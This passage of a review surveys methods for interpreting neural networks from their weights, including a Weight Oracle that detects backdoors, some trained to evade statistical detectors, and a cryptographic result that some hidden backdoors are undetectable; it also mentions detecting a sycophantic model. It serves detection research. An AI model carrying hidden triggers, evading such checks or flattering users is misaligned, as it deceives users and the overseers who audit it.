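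Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from an image-recognition model called InceptionV1, in which almost no neurons in the last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were interpretable. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

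In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts may have started with just one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

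If this is right, reading the weights becomes more promising, because a connection between two neurons is much easier to interpret when both have clear meanings. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a single job. Even if neurons have clear meanings, labelling them requires running the model to see which text activates them.

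### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied the smallest possible unit, the individual weight. They tested whether the nonzero weights of a weight-sparse transformer are easier to explain than the weights of an ordinary, dense model. Training forces most of a weight-sparse transformer's weights to be exactly zero, about 98% or 99% of them in the models they used.

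They set one MLP weight at a time to zero, ran the model on text and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python rules to describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (error with the rule − normal error) / (error without the weight − normal error).

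Suppose the normal error is 2.000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies brings the error down to 2.001, the recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

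| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The share of weights that passed the strictest test was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. Results from a single sample can be misleading, since most of the apparent successes in the table's dense models disappeared on new text.

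In one sparse model, a neuron that responded to numbers had nine nonzero input weights. Different weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, so the weights showed more detail than the neuron's overall behaviour did.

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases. They cover only patterns in nearby tokens, so the method would miss a weight whose importance depends on the meaning of a passage. Finding each rule also required running text through the model.

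The near-zero rates for dense models don't contradict Cammarata, because a neuron can have a clear function even if it depends on thousands of small input weights, none of which has a simple explanation by itself.

### A language model trained to read weights

Kabra and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to interpret weights, rather than relying on people or calculations as the methods above do. They fed it the rows of each weight matrix in place of words, and generated new target networks throughout training so that the model couldn't memorise them.

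The first experiment tested whether the reader could use weights to calculate what a target network would do. Each target was a one-layer transformer that sorted sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The reader learned to multiply a matrix by a vector, and its accuracy jumped from about 10% to 92% after about 2,000 training steps. But when it had to compute a whole MLP's output in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%, almost exactly what it could get by ignoring the MLP's weights and using only the vector that bypasses them.

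The researchers solved this by having the reader do five matrix multiplications, one in each pass, and ordinary code do the steps in between. The combined system gave the right answer 99% of the time on networks it hadn't seen. This shows that a language model can extract accurate information from raw weights. But calculating a network's answer to a given input is another way of running the network, so it isn't weight-only recovery.

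The second experiment came closer. Kabra and colleagues trained a reader, called a Weight Oracle, to answer questions about harmless oddities in small networks, such as whether any neurons were dead. They trained it on about 4,400 networks, none of which had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then asked it 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of which had backdoors, and combined its answers into a suspicion score for each network.

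The measure is AUROC, another name for the AUC used to score probes. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUROC was 0.93 on the standard type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. The table compares the oracle with a statistical detector that looks for unusual patterns in the attention weights.

| Type of backdoor in the mixture | Weight Oracle | Statistical detector |
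|---|---|---|
| Standard, trigger in first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to look normal to statistical detectors | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Much weaker than standard | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The statistical detector was slightly better on the type of backdoor it suited best, but no better than guessing on two others. The oracle's results were more even across types, which is useful when nobody knows which type to expect.

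The oracle would still raise too many false alarms for practical use. At the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 100 out of 10,000 networks had a backdoor, the oracle would flag 94 of them along with 1,980 clean networks, so fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct.

The oracle also detects signs that often accompany a backdoor, but it doesn't reveal the trigger or what the backdoor does. Its detection was worse overall when training started from the version that had been trained to simulate networks (an AUROC of 0.73 instead of 0.81). So the oracle seems to rely more on general statistics of the weights than on what the network computes. The target networks were also tiny, and Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in every weight would take too much compute beyond a few million parameters.

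### Reading a network as plain text

General-purpose models can also attempt to read weights without special training. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could identify the game a small network had been trained to play by reading its weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) summarises their report and tests whether the model might instead be recognising a familiar kind of network and guessing the rest.

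Ahmed trained small image-recognition networks with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights as text. Claude had no tools and no information about the images or classes. It was good at local calculations. For instance, it worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three updates, because some stored values start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each update, so a value near 0.9³ = 0.729 suggests three updates.

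Claude was much less reliable at identifying what the networks did. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs, for networks trained on it, but it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as an animal classifier and labelled its output for trees "frog".

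The most informative test changed the order of the CIFAR-10 outputs. The output weights separate vehicles from animals, and Claude found this division in its new position. But it then named the classes from memory, in their usual order, so all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

These results come from one reader and mostly from single runs, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for anyone, so they don't refute what Takehi and colleagues found with a different model. The results show that naming the right dataset is weak evidence of understanding a network, especially when the dataset is famous. Claude also said it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled those between. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) similarly describes frontier models as reading input layers.

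According to Ahmed's summary of the original report, GPT-6 Astra couldn't identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter or agree with its users. It could do so when it was also given the models' attention patterns, which are activations.

### Writing weights seems easier than reading them

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Claude agents wrote the weights of small transformers instead of training them. When the agents used Opus 5.5, the transformers reached 100% accuracy on new examples in every run, across 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication.

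The network that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces them with their difference and the smaller number. Starting from 12 and 8, it gets 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, so the answer is 4. For each of the 13 tasks, a new session rebuilt the network from a description of at most 200 words, and the rebuilt network was also 100% accurate.

Weights can therefore be completely understandable when someone designs them to be, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for this. Similarly, *WeightBench* (2026) found that language models could write working control programs as weights from scratch but weren't precise enough to repair existing networks without causing other damage.

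### What the methods need besides the weights

| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue test for induction heads | A hypothesis about what to look for | Two layers, attention only |
| Ahmed's test of Claude | Nothing | About 125,000 parameters |
| Kabra and colleagues' Weight Oracle | Training on thousands of other networks | About 2,000 parameters |
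| Golimblevskaia and colleagues' WeightLens | A trained transcoder and short test runs | 2 billion parameters |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules | Text, run again for each weight | 70 million parameters |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition | Text, run throughout training | 67 million parameters |
| Cao and colleagues' decomposition | 2 billion tokens of text | One matrix in a model with 8 billion parameters |
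| Cammarata's audit of neurons | Text that activates each neuron | Trillions of parameters |

The methods in the first three rows don't run the network under study, and researchers have tried them only on very small networks. All the results from models with billions of parameters depend on activations at some stage.

The other methods can still help with prediction. Once researchers have found a part and learned what it does, they may be able to predict its effect on prompts they haven't tried, as with the emoticon edit. But someone who had only a large language model's weights and could not run it would have no tested way to work out how its choices depend on the situation.

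### A limit from cryptography

Better tools may change that, but they can't work for every possible network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are networks with hidden conditional behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights.

This proves that such networks exist, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces them. The mechanisms researchers have found in trained models so far, such as induction heads, left recognisable signs. The result matters most when a model comes from someone who may have tampered with it, because finding nothing suspicious in the weights can't rule out tampering.
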